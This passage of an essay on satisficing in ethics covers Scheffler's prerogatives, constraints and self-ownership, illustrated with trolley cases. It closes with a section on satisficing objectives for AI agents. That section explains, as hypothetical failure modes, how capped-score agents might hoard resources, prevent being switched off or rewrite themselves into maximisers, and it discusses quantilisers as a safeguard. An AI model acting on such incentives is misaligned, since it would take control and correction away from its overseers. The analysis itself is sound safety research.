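| Theory | May Ann stay where she is? | May Ben push her? | May Ben leave her alone? |
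|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | No | Yes | No |
| Absolute threshold of 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chappell | Yes, if stepping forward takes more willpower than morality can demand | Yes | Only if pushing her takes more willpower than morality can demand |
| Weber, required ratio of 5 | Yes, because the ratio is 30 ÷ 30 = 1 | Yes | Only if pushing her burdens him by more than 6 units |

The theories that count burdens are worse for Ann than the simple threshold. They require people to do great good when it is easy, and saving the strangers is easy for Ben because Ann bears nearly all the burden. So he may have to kill her, although she didn't have to die for them.

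A satisficer might reply that killing Ann would be a heavy burden for Ben, as killing Bob might be for Mary. This burden could excuse Ben for not pushing Ann, but it couldn't make pushing her wrong. It would also protect Ann least from the people most dangerous to her, such as a calm and committed maximiser who is sure he is doing the right thing.

### Scheffler's theory

Some philosophers accept both Ann's permission and Ben's. Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) explores what he calls hybrid theories, on which people may always do what is best but don't always have to.

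Scheffler begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity by separating their actions from their own convictions. He thinks the problem arises because people care about their families and projects far more than these matter to the world as a whole, yet consequentialism lets them devote time to these things only in strict proportion to the overall good it does. A rule that required the best act half the time and allowed anything the other half would be a poor remedy, because it would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist who could be as cruel as he liked.

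Scheffler instead lets each agent give extra weight to her own interests. In a later essay he calls the multiplier M. An agent may do an act P unless there is some alternative A for which both of these are true:

- A has a better outcome than P when everyone's interests count equally.
- The total net loss to others if she does P instead of A is more than M times her own net loss if she does A instead of P.

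Let M be 2.5. If Ann stays, the strangers lose 60 units. If she steps forward, she loses 30, which counts as 75. Since 60 is less than 75, she may stay. With three strangers on the track, their loss would be 90, and she would have to die for them. Scheffler leaves open how large M should be and whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them.

The best act always passes this test, because no alternative satisfies the first condition. So Ben may push Ann. If he leaves her alone, the strangers lose 60 and Ann keeps 30, so others lose 30 on balance. He must therefore push her unless he would lose at least 12 units by doing so, which count as 30.

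Ann may resist up to a point. She may cling to a railing, because if Ben fails to move her, the outcome is the same as if she had stayed where she was. Ben may also prise her fingers loose. Neither acts wrongly, and the stronger one wins. But if Ann can stop Ben only by killing him, the loss to others is 90 units, for the two strangers and Ben, while her own life still counts as only 75. She therefore may not kill him, even though he is trying to kill her and she may refuse to die for the strangers.

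The later essay considers adding a ban on harming people when the harm doesn't bring about the best outcome. This responds to critics who said the extra weight would let people harm others for their own gain. The ban wouldn't protect Ann, because pushing her does bring about the best outcome.

### Is an unprotected option worth having?

Ann could complain that the prerogative is of little use to her if anyone who can do more good by killing her may do so. Scheffler lists Kamm (1985) and Larry Alexander (1987) among the critics who come very close to saying that anyone who accepts the prerogative must accept constraints too, but the objection of theirs that he answers is the one about harming people for one's own gain. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) states Ann's complaint more clearly, developing a line of thought from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The paper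 accepts a prerogative not to sacrifice oneself for the best outcome, and argues that the rationale for this prerogative requires that other people be forbidden to suppress its exercise, even for the overall good.

Boran (2005) reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to rights in *Sur la portée des prérogatives personnelles*. Her example is Sophie, a music student who wants to become a cellist and may practise instead of giving all her time to fighting poverty. Boran argues that Sophie's projects express her interests, that interests of this kind can ground rights, and that rights restrict what everyone else may do. Each person's prerogative, including Sophie's, therefore comes with constraints on everyone else.

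This argument depends mainly on the step from interests to rights, which a defender of hybrid theories can reject. The two strangers also have an interest in staying alive, so we need to know why Ann's interest would give her a right that Ben not kill her even when killing her would protect twice as many equally strong interests.

Scheffler considers several ways to argue from the prerogative to constraints. The simplest argument is that constraints keep people from becoming slaves of the impersonal standpoint. He answers that a permission to do less than the best already achieves this. To justify a constraint, we need a reason to forbid the best act. Bennett (1989) agrees in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*. He separates the complaint that consequentialism demands too much from the complaint that it permits too much, and points out that someone who wants release from a demand isn't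 asking for further restrictions.

Perhaps constraints better respect the personal standpoint, because they let us judge people by the nature of their own actions and not by how much good they do. Scheffler replies that doing good can be a personal project too. Ben may want to save the strangers because he feels sorry for them, and he may identify with this aim as fully as Sophie does with her music. A constraint against pushing Ann would then stop him from doing what he cares about.

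Nozick argued that Ann is a separate person with only one life, that she gets nothing in return for losing it, and that "no one is entitled to force this upon him". Scheffler accepts that people are separate but denies that this settles the matter. In his example, an agent can harm one person to prevent others from doing the same harm to five. Somebody will be harmed without compensation whatever the agent does, so Scheffler asks why it isn't at least permissible to choose the smaller number. The strangers on the track could ask the same question, since each also has only one life.

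These replies show that accepting the prerogative without constraints is consistent. Whether the prerogative is worth much without them depends on what it is for. Scheffler thinks the personal standpoint matters mainly because of how it shapes people's motives and choices. On that view, the prerogative still benefits Ann, because she doesn't have to choose her own death and has no reason to feel guilty for staying where she is. Ben's push kills her, but it doesn't require her to decide anything.

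Someone who turned to satisficing because maximising would require her to give up too much has less reason to be content. Clara loses the same €20,000 whether she gives it away because she is morally required to or a maximiser takes it. If she objected to the loss, satisficing protects her only from having to give the money away, and a maximiser can still take it. Satisficing gives her what she wanted only if she objected to being required to give.

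Muñoz calls Scheffler's position "radically disunified" because it posits no moral link between sacrificing yourself and having others sacrifice you. He admits he is assuming it is too early to stop looking for a link. If pushing Ann is wrong, it would be strange for that to have nothing to do with her freedom to refuse, but someone who doubts that pushing her is wrong has no coincidence to explain.

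### Relying on other people to do only enough

Satisficers might hope to manage without constraints if maximisers are rare. Ben may push Ann, but someone happy with an outcome of 40 has no particular wish to.

This makes Ann's safety depend on who is nearby. Suppose one person in a hundred is a maximiser, and fifty randomly chosen people are close enough to push her. The chance that at least one of them is a maximiser is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Some of the others may also push Ann out of pity for the strangers, since a satisficing theory lets them do more than enough.

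It also matters that 40 was good enough. If the threshold were 50, leaving Ann alone would not be good enough, and the only available outcome that was good enough would be the one in which she dies. Ben would have to push her, even if he were a satisficer who never does more than he must. The fewer maximisers there are, the more this matters, because it puts Ann in danger from ordinary dutiful people whenever things are bad enough.

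With a threshold of 40, a bystander may hold Ben back to protect Ann, since the resulting outcome is sufficient, but may also help him push. On Chappell's theory, the bystander must let Ben go ahead if standing aside takes no more willpower than intervening, because holding him back would prevent a better outcome without sparing the bystander any effort. The rule against gratuitously preventing good, which forbade Nora to cut the fuel line, therefore also forbids defending Ann in this case.

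The bystanders couldn't consistently condemn Ben afterwards either. With the threshold at 40, he did better than morality required, so his act was supererogatory on the usual definition, and people normally praise such acts.

People might instead agree to leave one another alone. Boran imagines two neighbours, one who burns wood in his garden and one who does noisy carpentry in his. Each does best if only the other holds back, but both are better off if both hold back than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and she argues that they can escape it by accepting moral restrictions.

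The agreement works because each neighbour gives something up and gains more in return, but a maximiser isn't bargaining for his own advantage. Ben might sign an agreement not to kill anyone, because a society with such an agreement is usually safer and happier. But if he judges acts only by their outcomes, he will break it when breaking it is best, and we have stipulated that nobody will find out about Ann. He will keep the agreement even then only if it binds him for some reason other than its good effects.

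### A ceiling on how much good people may do

A satisficer could try to stop maximisers by setting an upper limit as well as a minimum, so that an act would be permissible only if its outcome was good enough but not too good. This hypothetical rule gives up value promotion, so the proof that the best act is always permissible no longer applies.

Suppose the floor is 40 and the ceiling is 70. Killing Ann would raise the world from 40 to 70, which doesn't exceed the ceiling, so Ben may still push her. A ceiling of 60 would stop him, but it would stop many other people too. For example, suppose Ben could also throw a rope that reaches only one of the strangers, or pull a brake that saves everyone.

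| What Ben does | Value | Ceiling of 70 | Ceiling of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Pushes Ann and saves both strangers | 70 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Throws the rope and saves one stranger | 70 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Pulls the brake and saves both strangers | 100 | Wrong | Wrong |

With a ceiling of 70, Ben may save the strangers by killing Ann but not by pulling the brake. When two acts save the same people and only one of them kills somebody, the harmless act has the better outcome, so any ceiling low enough to forbid the killing also forbids the harmless rescue. A ceiling that low also forbids Ann from giving her life for the strangers, which most people would consider heroic.

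Adjusting the ceiling can't solve this, because pushing Ann and throwing the rope have outcomes of equal value. Limiting how much Ben may *improve* the world wouldn't help either, since both acts improve it by 30. Vallentyne distinguishes value promotion from the more basic assumption that permissibility depends only on the value of outcomes. Any theory that keeps the basic assumption must treat the push and the rope alike, whether it uses a floor, a ceiling or both. It can separate them only by changing the values, for instance by counting a killing as worse than an accidental death.

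A different kind of limit would work. Suppose nobody may impose a loss of more than 5 units on another person without her consent. Ben could then throw the rope or pull the brake, Ann could still volunteer, and the maximiser would have to leave most of Clara's money alone. But this rule is a constraint, because it limits what people may do to one another even when doing more would bring about a better outcome.

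## Can a satisficing theory justify the constraints?

Satisficers want constraints because a maximiser like Ben might harm them. They also need protection from one another, since permission to do less than the best can include permission to hurt people for profit.

Suppose a farmer can divert a stream onto his own fields, gaining 10 units of well-being while his neighbours downstream lose 40. Leaving the stream alone would be better overall by 30 units. But under Scheffler's prerogative, he may give extra weight to his own interests. If they count five times as much as other people's, his gain has a weight of 5 × 10 = 50, which is more than his neighbours' loss of 40, so he may divert the stream.

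Kagan raised this objection in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). His own example is killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Lowering the multiplier wouldn't help, because most of us believe we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Any multiplier high enough to let us keep that money will also let us kill the uncle, because the formula depends on the size of the loss to other people, not on who causes it.

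Some satisficing theories have the same fault. Under an absolute threshold, the farmer may take the water if the outcome is still good enough. On Weber's view, he may take it if the required ratio of extra good to extra burden is 5, because leaving the stream alone does 30 more units of good for 10 more units of burden, a ratio of 3. Rogers and Chappell do better. Rogers forbids the diversion because it makes the situation worse than it was, and Chappell can say that anyone with adequate concern for his neighbours would make the effort to leave their water alone.

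### Scheffler's attempts to limit the option

Scheffler replies that Kagan counts only the money. A typical person who killed his uncle would get the $10,000 but would also suffer fear, shame and self-loathing, and might go to prison. He may well be better off sparing his uncle, in which case he has no loss to multiply by five. Someone who pays $10,000 to save a stranger, however, does end up poorer. A theory can therefore use the same multiplier in both cases, permitting us to keep our money but forbidding the murder.

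This seems to reward psychopaths, who can kill without any of these feelings. Scheffler answers that not all the penalties are psychological, and that a man's lack of qualms doesn't show that killing is good for him. But even if Scheffler is right about murder, the farmer's case is harder to deal with, because diverting a stream may be legal and plenty of normal people could do it without being troubled by it.

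Scheffler also points out that a world where people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one where they kept their savings. No single killing has such terrible consequences, though, and his prerogative judges acts one at a time. He therefore considers judging rules instead, so that harming others for gain is forbidden because the general practice would be so bad. He admits that this would require explaining how to weigh an agent's interests against everyone else's when choosing rules. Some would also say that the argument supports only a rule of thumb.

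A simpler solution is the ban mentioned earlier on any harm that doesn't bring about the best outcome, which protects the uncle and the farmer's neighbours. Scheffler describes the objection that the reason for having a prerogative doesn't support this ban. That reason is that people care about their own lives out of proportion to their importance in the world, which is equally true of a farmer who takes water and one who refuses to share it. We could defend the ban by adding that harming is worse than allowing harm, but this seems to give us a reason to forbid Ben to push Ann as well, which would turn the ban into a full constraint.

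The ban also has the strange implication that a person may harm others if he does the most good possible, but not if he only does more good than he has to. In one of Scheffler's examples, Edward has three options. His favourite harms nobody but has the worst outcome. He could achieve a better outcome by making a moderate sacrifice and harming someone, or the best outcome by making an extraordinary sacrifice. Under the ban, he may choose his favourite option or the extraordinary sacrifice, but not the moderate one. The verdicts would be the same if the best outcome also required him to harm someone.

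### Committing one violation to prevent five

A full constraint would apply to Ben too, but it is hard to say why anyone should accept one. Suppose that unless Ben breaks an innocent person's arm, five other people will each break an innocent person's arm. The injuries are equally bad, Ben has no other way to prevent them, and nothing else is at stake. A constraint against breaking arms forbids him to act, so five people suffer instead of one. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler asks, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

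He traces the puzzle to what he calls maximising rationality, the idea that if you accept that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then other things being equal it is rational to choose that option. Everyone relies on this idea, including people who reject consequentialism, so the puzzle troubles them too.

Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by denying that we can meaningfully call the outcome of an unjust act "better". Scheffler answers that we can state the puzzle without comparing whole outcomes, because we need only count the violations and agree that it would be preferable if none occurred.

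A defender of constraints might say that Ben's moral goal is only to avoid breaking arms himself, and that the total number broken doesn't matter morally. The defender must then explain why Ben shouldn't break an arm whenever he could profit from it. The natural explanation is that breaking arms is objectionable from a point of view that includes more than his own interests, but from that point of view five broken arms seem worse than one. Egoism avoids this puzzle because it holds that only the agent's own advantage matters.

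Satisficing can explain why Ben *may* refuse to break one arm to prevent five broken arms, but not why he *must* refuse, as a constraint requires. Satisficers deny that we must pursue every goal as far as we can, so Ben needn't minimise the number of broken arms. But even if five broken arms would be an acceptable result, that doesn't explain why it would be wrong for him to bring the number down to one.

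Scheffler thinks a successful defence of constraints could show either that they are compatible with maximising rationality after all, or that there is more to rationality than maximising. He doesn't claim that either is impossible.

### Vallentyne's rights

*Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* defends the latter form. Vallentyne argues that forbidding the best act is irrational only if nothing but the value of outcomes bears on permissibility. He thinks people's rights also bear on it, and that at least some of them take priority over value.

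As with the neighbour's truck, people can waive these rights by consenting. A ban on killing that applied regardless of consent would forbid voluntary euthanasia, and Vallentyne thinks such a ban fails to respect the person it is meant to protect. He is inclined to say that young children and some animals have rights that protect their interests rather than their choices, so an act in a child's interest doesn't violate such a right.

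This gives Vallentyne an answer to the puzzle about the broken arms. If a right meant only that broken arms are bad, Ben should reduce the number of them. Vallentyne says that respect for persons matters, not respect for constraints, so we can't simply trade one person's rights for another's.

A critic can still ask why respect for six people doesn't favour saving five of them from the same treatment. Vallentyne admits that there is a harder case, in which Smith will steal $100 from Jones several times later unless he steals $100 from Jones now. Jones is the only victim either way, so the separateness of persons can't explain why Smith must not steal the money now. Vallentyne allows that it may be irrational to forbid a violation that spares the same victim more violations, but he doesn't settle the question.

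Satisficers would get much of what they want even from a right that it was permissible to violate whenever doing so would prevent more violations. Such a right would still protect Ann, because a runaway cart doesn't violate the strangers' rights. It would also protect Clara's savings from a maximiser who wanted to relieve poverty, at least where no one had caused the poverty by violating the rights of the poor.

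But satisficing contributes nothing to the argument for these rights. Vallentyne's claim that people must respect rights is separate from his claim that they needn't do the most good they can. A maximiser could accept the same rights and require everyone to do the most good possible without violating them.

### Owning oneself

A theory would be more unified if one idea explained both why Ann may refuse to die for the strangers and why Ben may not force her to. The philosopher Seth Lazar connects options with self-ownership, which includes a special authority over one's own interests.

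An example in *Accommodating Options* shows why Lazar doesn't explain options by cost alone. Some manna that nobody has a prior claim to falls from heaven. You would get 100 units of happiness from it, and I would get 10. Lazar thinks it would be morally best for you to take it, but that you may leave it for me if you want to. The cost of taking it can't explain this permission, because taking it is better for you. He explains it instead by saying that the choice should be yours, because the difference between the two acts depends on your own well-being.

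This idea extends naturally to constraints. If Ann's life is hers, she may decide whether to give it up for the strangers, and Ben may not decide for her. Ownership also separates the cases that Kagan's objection treats alike. Someone who declines to spend $10,000 on a stranger keeps his own money, whereas someone who kills his uncle for $10,000 takes a life that belongs to another person, and the size of the gain doesn't matter.

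Self-ownership doesn't solve Scheffler's puzzle by itself, since Ben could save five people's arms, and those people own their arms too. We don't usually think that someone may steal one car to prevent five other thefts, so ownership seems to work as a constraint, not a goal. But this only shows that such constraints are familiar, and someone who finds them irrational for arms will find them irrational for cars too.

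It also needs a limit, or Ann would never have to give up anything for anyone. Lazar agrees that we may not favour our own interests without limit. On his proposed rule, an act is permissible if and only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- No morally better act has reasonable extra costs for the agent.
- The act is worse than every such alternative only because of costs that the agent herself would bear.

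The rule leaves open what makes one act morally better than another, so it can accommodate constraints. Lazar also distinguishes how much better an act is from how much we may require someone to give up to do it. A defender of constraints can therefore require the farmer to give up 10 units to avoid causing a loss of 40, without requiring him to do the same whenever he could prevent a similar loss.

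If Clara has authority over her money, that authority does not depend on whether the world meets the threshold for being good enough. Its limits might depend on how much others need her help and what she would lose by giving it, but neither of these is such a threshold.

### Ranking outcomes from the agent's standpoint

In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Douglas Portmore tries to accommodate constraints without giving up consequentialism. He distinguishes two ways a theory might forbid Ben to break an arm. It might set an absolute limit on what Ben may do in pursuit of any goal, as Nozick's did. Or it might give Ben the goal of not breaking arms himself, and give this goal priority over minimising the total. Portmore prefers the second. He combines an agent-relative form of consequentialism, in which the ranking of outcomes can differ from one agent to another, with a Kantian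 theory of value, and calls the result "Kantsequentialism".

Suppose an agent-relative ranking requires Ben to treat an arm he breaks himself as ten times as bad as one that somebody else breaks. Breaking one arm then counts as −10 for him, and letting the others break five counts as −5, so leaving the arm alone is best from his own standpoint. We saw a consequentialist treat Nora's promise in this way, though van Roojen argued against understanding such reasons as a kind of value.

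Vallentyne has a different objection to rankings of this sort. Suppose Jones will later kill four other people unless he kills Smith now. If Jones cares only about minimising his own violations, he must kill Smith. This seems to show as little respect for Smith as killing him to prevent murders by other people.

A ranking can avoid this result by also taking account of time. Vallentyne describes one on which a violation of rights is worse than any loss of well-being, and an earlier violation is worse than any number of later ones. Maximising then forbids Jones from killing Smith now. Vallentyne accepts that a theory with this ranking largely escapes his objection. It still differs slightly from a strict theory of constraints, because it permits at least one option even when every option violates someone's rights immediately. A strict theory might say that they are all wrong.

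Agent-relative rankings work much less well for satisficers, because satisficing permits acts that are not the best. In the case of Ann and Ben, the outcome was worth 40 if he left her alone and 70 if he pushed her. Suppose killing her counts as an extra loss of 50 from Ben's standpoint, so pushing her is worth only 20 to him. Suppose we also count the well-being of a prosperous town that the cart doesn't threaten, which adds 100 to both outcomes.

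| What we count | Value for Ben if he leaves Ann alone | Value for Ben if he pushes her | May he push her if he must maximise? | With an absolute threshold of 40? | With a threshold of 80 per cent of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people at the track | 40 | 20 | No | No | No |
| The prosperous town as well | 140 | 120 | No | Yes | Yes |

Maximising protects Ann in both cases because pushing her is never the best act from Ben's standpoint. Satisficing lets him push her once the world is good enough, even though pushing her is now worse by his own ranking. A satisficer could increase the extra loss to 200, but a richer town would cancel that out. She could also say that no outcome in which Ben kills an innocent person is good enough. This would protect Ann, but it is just a constraint expressed as a condition on "enough", and we would still need a reason for it.

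Portmore doesn't need a threshold to explain options either. *Accommodating Options* discusses an earlier principle of his that uses two rankings. An act is permissible unless the agent has both more moral reason and more reason overall to want the outcome of some alternative. Ann may stay where she is if stepping forward is morally better but, once her own life is counted, not better overall. Lazar objects that this gives the wrong account of the manna. If it is morally best for you to take it, taking it ranks higher on both, so you may not leave it for me. If it isn't morally best, you may take it only as a permitted act of selfishness.

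### What remains of satisficing

Whether a theory with constraints is consequentialist depends partly on how consequentialism is defined. By Vallentyne's definition, his own theory of rights isn't consequentialist, because it sometimes forbids the best act. A theory that relies on an agent-relative ranking can be consequentialist by his definition, though he notes that many authors reserve the word for theories that rank outcomes the same way for everyone. Portmore sees no conflict between being an act-consequentialist and being a deontologist, meaning someone who grounds constraints in a duty to respect people.

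For satisficers, the more important question is what the threshold still does. Lazar imagines a burning building with ten strangers inside and three doors.

| Choice | Strangers saved | Cost to you |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | None |
| Door A | 1 | None |
| Door B | 4 | Moderate bruising |
| Door C | 10 | Third-degree burns over your whole body |

He supposes that we can require you to accept bruises to save three more people, but not terrible burns to save another six. The least you can do is therefore to go through door B and save four people. We don't have to decide beforehand that saving four is enough. If door C led only to bruises, the least you could do would be to save all ten.

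Lazar concludes that satisficers build an unmotivated threshold into their theory when they could derive a minimum from costs. That seems right about thresholds of good, but we also need an explanation of which costs count as "reasonable", including why six lives don't justify the burns and whether sixty would. Weber has the same difficulty with his ratio.

Once a theory has constraints that protect people from harm and options that take account of sacrifice, a threshold of good matters mainly when the agent could do better without losing anything or wronging anyone. Achilles is in that position, and his case is one of the least attractive for satisficers. Hurka's claim that nobody has a duty to make a contented person ecstatic might still give the threshold a role, but a much smaller one than answering the complaints against maximising.

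### When constraints are demanding

Constraints can themselves require large sacrifices. In Vallentyne's example, you must give up a million dollars that you could steal without being caught. The sacrifice is worse for a parent whose child will die without a new kidney. Lazar says it would surely be wrong to kill a stranger to get one, even though the parent must then watch the child die. If the stranger's organs could save two of her children, and killing him had no further bad effects, maximising would require her to kill him, whereas constraints would require her to let both children die.

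Most constraints are much easier to obey than a duty to help others. Scheffler points out that preventing starvation in distant countries would take a great deal of our money, while refraining from mailing poisoned food there requires almost no sacrifice. But we must normally obey a constraint even when doing so requires a large sacrifice. A satisficer can't accept this if she thinks morality may never require more than a certain sacrifice. If she limits only what people must give up to *help* others, she needs to explain why the same limit doesn't apply to what they must give up to avoid harming them.

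Self-ownership offers an explanation. The kidney belongs to the stranger, so the constraint doesn't require the parent to give up anything of her own. This makes the constraint fairer but no easier for her to bear, so the case for constraints can't rest on the complaint that maximising demands too much.

### Disasters

Few people would say that Ben must not push Ann if pushing her were the only way to save a million lives. Vallentyne leaves open whether rights can be overridden in a catastrophe, but if they can, constraints need their own threshold.

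Portmore describes a way to build a threshold into an absolute constraint, which the philosopher Frances Kamm calls specifying the constraint. The constraint might forbid killing an innocent person unless this saves at least 1,000 lives. When there is only a risk of killing someone, the required number falls in proportion to the risk. In Portmore's example, Paola could spin a wheel that would certainly save 499 people but has a 50 per cent chance of killing a bystander called Aditya. She may not spin it, because she would need to save at least 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 people.

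A theory that weighs goals against one another limits the constraint in a different way. If an arm that Ben breaks counts ten times as much for him as an arm someone else breaks, he may break one arm to prevent other people from breaking eleven. The multiplier then sets the threshold, and we can ask why it should be ten and not twenty. Portmore also mentions Bernard Williams's suggestion that some catastrophes are beyond morality, so that killing would be neither permissible nor impermissible. On this view we don't need a number at which killing becomes permissible, but we still need to know how bad a situation must be before morality no longer applies.

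A satisficing threshold marks the point where people may stop doing good. This differs from the threshold for disasters, beyond which people may violate rights to do good. Knowing where one threshold lies doesn't tell us where the other does, and a theory may need both.

The point at which Ann must sacrifice herself can also differ from the point at which Ben may sacrifice her. Kagan observes that it can be wrong to impose a sacrifice on someone who is morally required to make it. With the multiplier of 2.5 used earlier, Ann had to step in front of the cart to save three strangers. If the constraint against killing her stops applying only when 1,000 lives are at stake, she must give up her life whenever the cart threatens between 3 and 999 people, but nobody may force her to. At 1,000, Ben may push her, and he might be required to unless doing so would be a great burden for him.

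## Does a satisficing objective keep an AI agent's behaviour bounded?

AI researchers took up satisficing for a different reason from moral philosophers. They don't worry about how much a machine has to give up. They worry that a machine that maximises a score will do harm whenever the score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI.)

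Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no score, however well designed, will capture the designers' intentions exactly, and that no trained system will satisfy even the written score exactly. These gaps may do little harm at first, but under strong optimisation a higher score can start to come with a worse result for the designers. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. An agent that stopped at a good enough score might never reach that point.

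Suppose an AI agent controls machinery in the flooded town and has to fill 100 sandbags by nightfall. It could maximise a score that stops rising at 100 bags. It could accept any plan whose expected score is high enough. Or it could pick at random from the better plans that a sensible person might have chosen.

### Capping the score

Suppose each bag is worth one point, up to a maximum of 100. Further bags add nothing, so the agent has no reason to dig up the whole riverbank. But it still maximises its *expected* score, which depends on how likely it is to succeed. If its plan has a 0.99 chance of filling 100 bags and otherwise fills none, the expected score is 99. A spare generator that raised the chance to 0.999 would raise the expected score to 99.9, and a second that raised the chance to 0.9999 would bring it to 99.99.

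Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but the gains never fall to zero, and nothing else in the score offsets them. The agent therefore benefits from collecting spare machines, preventing anyone from switching it off before the job is done, and repeatedly checking its work. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong remarks that an agent with a capped score for making paperclips would "obsessively count" the ones it already had.

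Penalising the agent for using resources would help. If the objective deducted 0.05 points for each spare generator, the agent would take the first, which gains 0.9, and the second, which gains 0.09, but not a third, which would gain only 0.009. Such a small penalty is enough because the cap leaves so little to gain. Without a cap, a third generator might fill thousands more bags, and a penalty of 0.05 points would make no difference. But the penalty works only for things the designers thought to include. If they forgot about a generator that belongs to the hospital, the agent would have a reason to take it for a gain of 0.009 points.

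### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Armstrong uses the word "satisficer" only for an agent that seeks a certain expected score and then stops. If its target is an expected nine paperclips, the agent stops once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It has no reason to keep counting them to become more certain.

However, this agent may accept a gamble that will almost certainly fail, just as the fund could pay for a long-shot project. One reply to Armstrong gives the example of a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which meets the target because the expected number is ten. An agent whose score is capped at nine would refuse this gamble.

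Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer which can alter its own program may turn into a maximiser:

1. An agent that maximises the expected score does at least as well, by that measure, as an agent that sometimes settles for less.
2. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it would also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan.
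3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting its own program is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the target.

He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers can ban every variant of this manoeuvre. Another reply is that a satisficer needn't change itself. It could build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it, and that maximiser might carry on after the satisficer had stopped.

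The argument relies on the fact that a threshold always permits the best act, as it did when Ben pushed Ann. But a satisficer might not choose a plan just because its rule permits it. Several people have asked in reply why an agent that could reach its target as a satisficer would bother to become a maximiser. Armstrong answers that becoming a maximiser is enough to meet the agent's requirement, whereas staying as it is might not be, because if doing nothing were always enough, the agent would never get anything done.

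That shows only that the agent must do something, and it could fill the sandbags in the ordinary way. The threshold doesn't determine which of the satisfactory plans it picks. Suppose it follows Simon's rule and takes the first satisfactory plan it finds. If it searches through short programs first, it might find "become a maximiser" before a detailed schedule for shovels and trucks, but it probably won't if it searches through things that local builders have done before.

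A reply by BruceyB describes a case in which a satisficer *has* to change. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten.

| How Sally plays | If she loses the toss | If she wins | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays a satisficer | 8 | 9, because nine is enough | 8.5 |
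| Becomes a maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, she would reach her target by becoming a maximiser but not by staying a satisficer. She could avoid rewriting herself by committing to a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the first prize. But Armstrong says she would then already be behaving like a maximiser. He adds that an agent that can't work out every strategy in advance might become a maximiser as a precaution.

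The example depends on an ambitious target, since nobody can expect more than nine paperclips from this show. With a target of 8.5, Sally could remain a satisficer. An agent with an easy target can settle for less later and still meet it, so it has much less reason to become a maximiser.

A designer might also require that the expected score never fall below the target once the agent has reached it. Armstrong thinks such an agent would then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no new evidence could lower its expected score. That might be safe, but the agent couldn't be used to run a pump through the night.

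A designer could also set a target range. In one reply's example, the agent scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. The agent would score 0 if it turned itself into a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot the range. Armstrong objects that this agent is just a maximiser with a limited score. He is right, but the range does block step 2 of his argument, because producing more is no longer at least as good as producing enough.

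Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents with target ranges, which combine a floor with a ceiling. A ceiling on Ben's rescues was absurd, but few people would object to forbidding a machine to fill more than 110 sandbags.

The range could apply to either the expected or the actual number of bags. If the expected number has to be between 90 and 110, the agent could toss a coin between a plan that fills none and one that fills 200, since the average is 100. If the actual number has to be in the range, and the agent maximises the chance of this, it again gains from every spare generator that makes success more certain. The designers would need another rule to exclude extreme plans.

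### Sampling from actions that people trust

Taylor's design, the quantiliser, limits how far an agent can depart from familiar behaviour. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to its original probability. If *q* is 0.01, the agent picks from the best 1 per cent of what a person might do.

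MIRI calls this a formalisation of satisficing, although an action qualifies by ranking high enough among the things people do, not by meeting an absolute or comparative threshold.

To work out how much harm this allows, let P(a) be the trusted probability of an action *a*, and let H(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative.

1. The actions that the agent keeps have a total trusted probability of q.
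2. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the agent divides each of them by q. Every other action gets a probability of 0.
3. So the agent takes any given action with a probability of at most P(a) ÷ q.
4. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which would be a disaster. In the worst case, the disastrous plan also has the highest score.

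| q | Number of plans the agent picks from | Chance of disaster in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | Certain |

In the last row, the agent maximises within the list of plans and causes the disaster. With q at 0.01, the disaster is a hundred times as likely as it would be with a person in charge, but it probably won't happen.

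The designers don't have to know which plan is disastrous, or even what kind of harm to look for. If they want the same guarantee against every possible kind of harm, no agent can get a higher expected score than a quantiliser. An agent that took some action with a probability above P(a) ÷ q would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Within that limit on each action's probability, an agent gets the highest expected score by giving as much probability as it can to the top-ranked actions, as a quantiliser does.

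Taylor also uses the bound to answer the worry that an agent might build a maximiser. If a person given the same task would build one only once in a million times, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 times. MIRI also gives the example of an agent that has to reduce cancer, which it could do by making another fatal illness more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A poorly designed score might rate this plan highly, but people would almost never choose it, so a quantiliser rarely would either.

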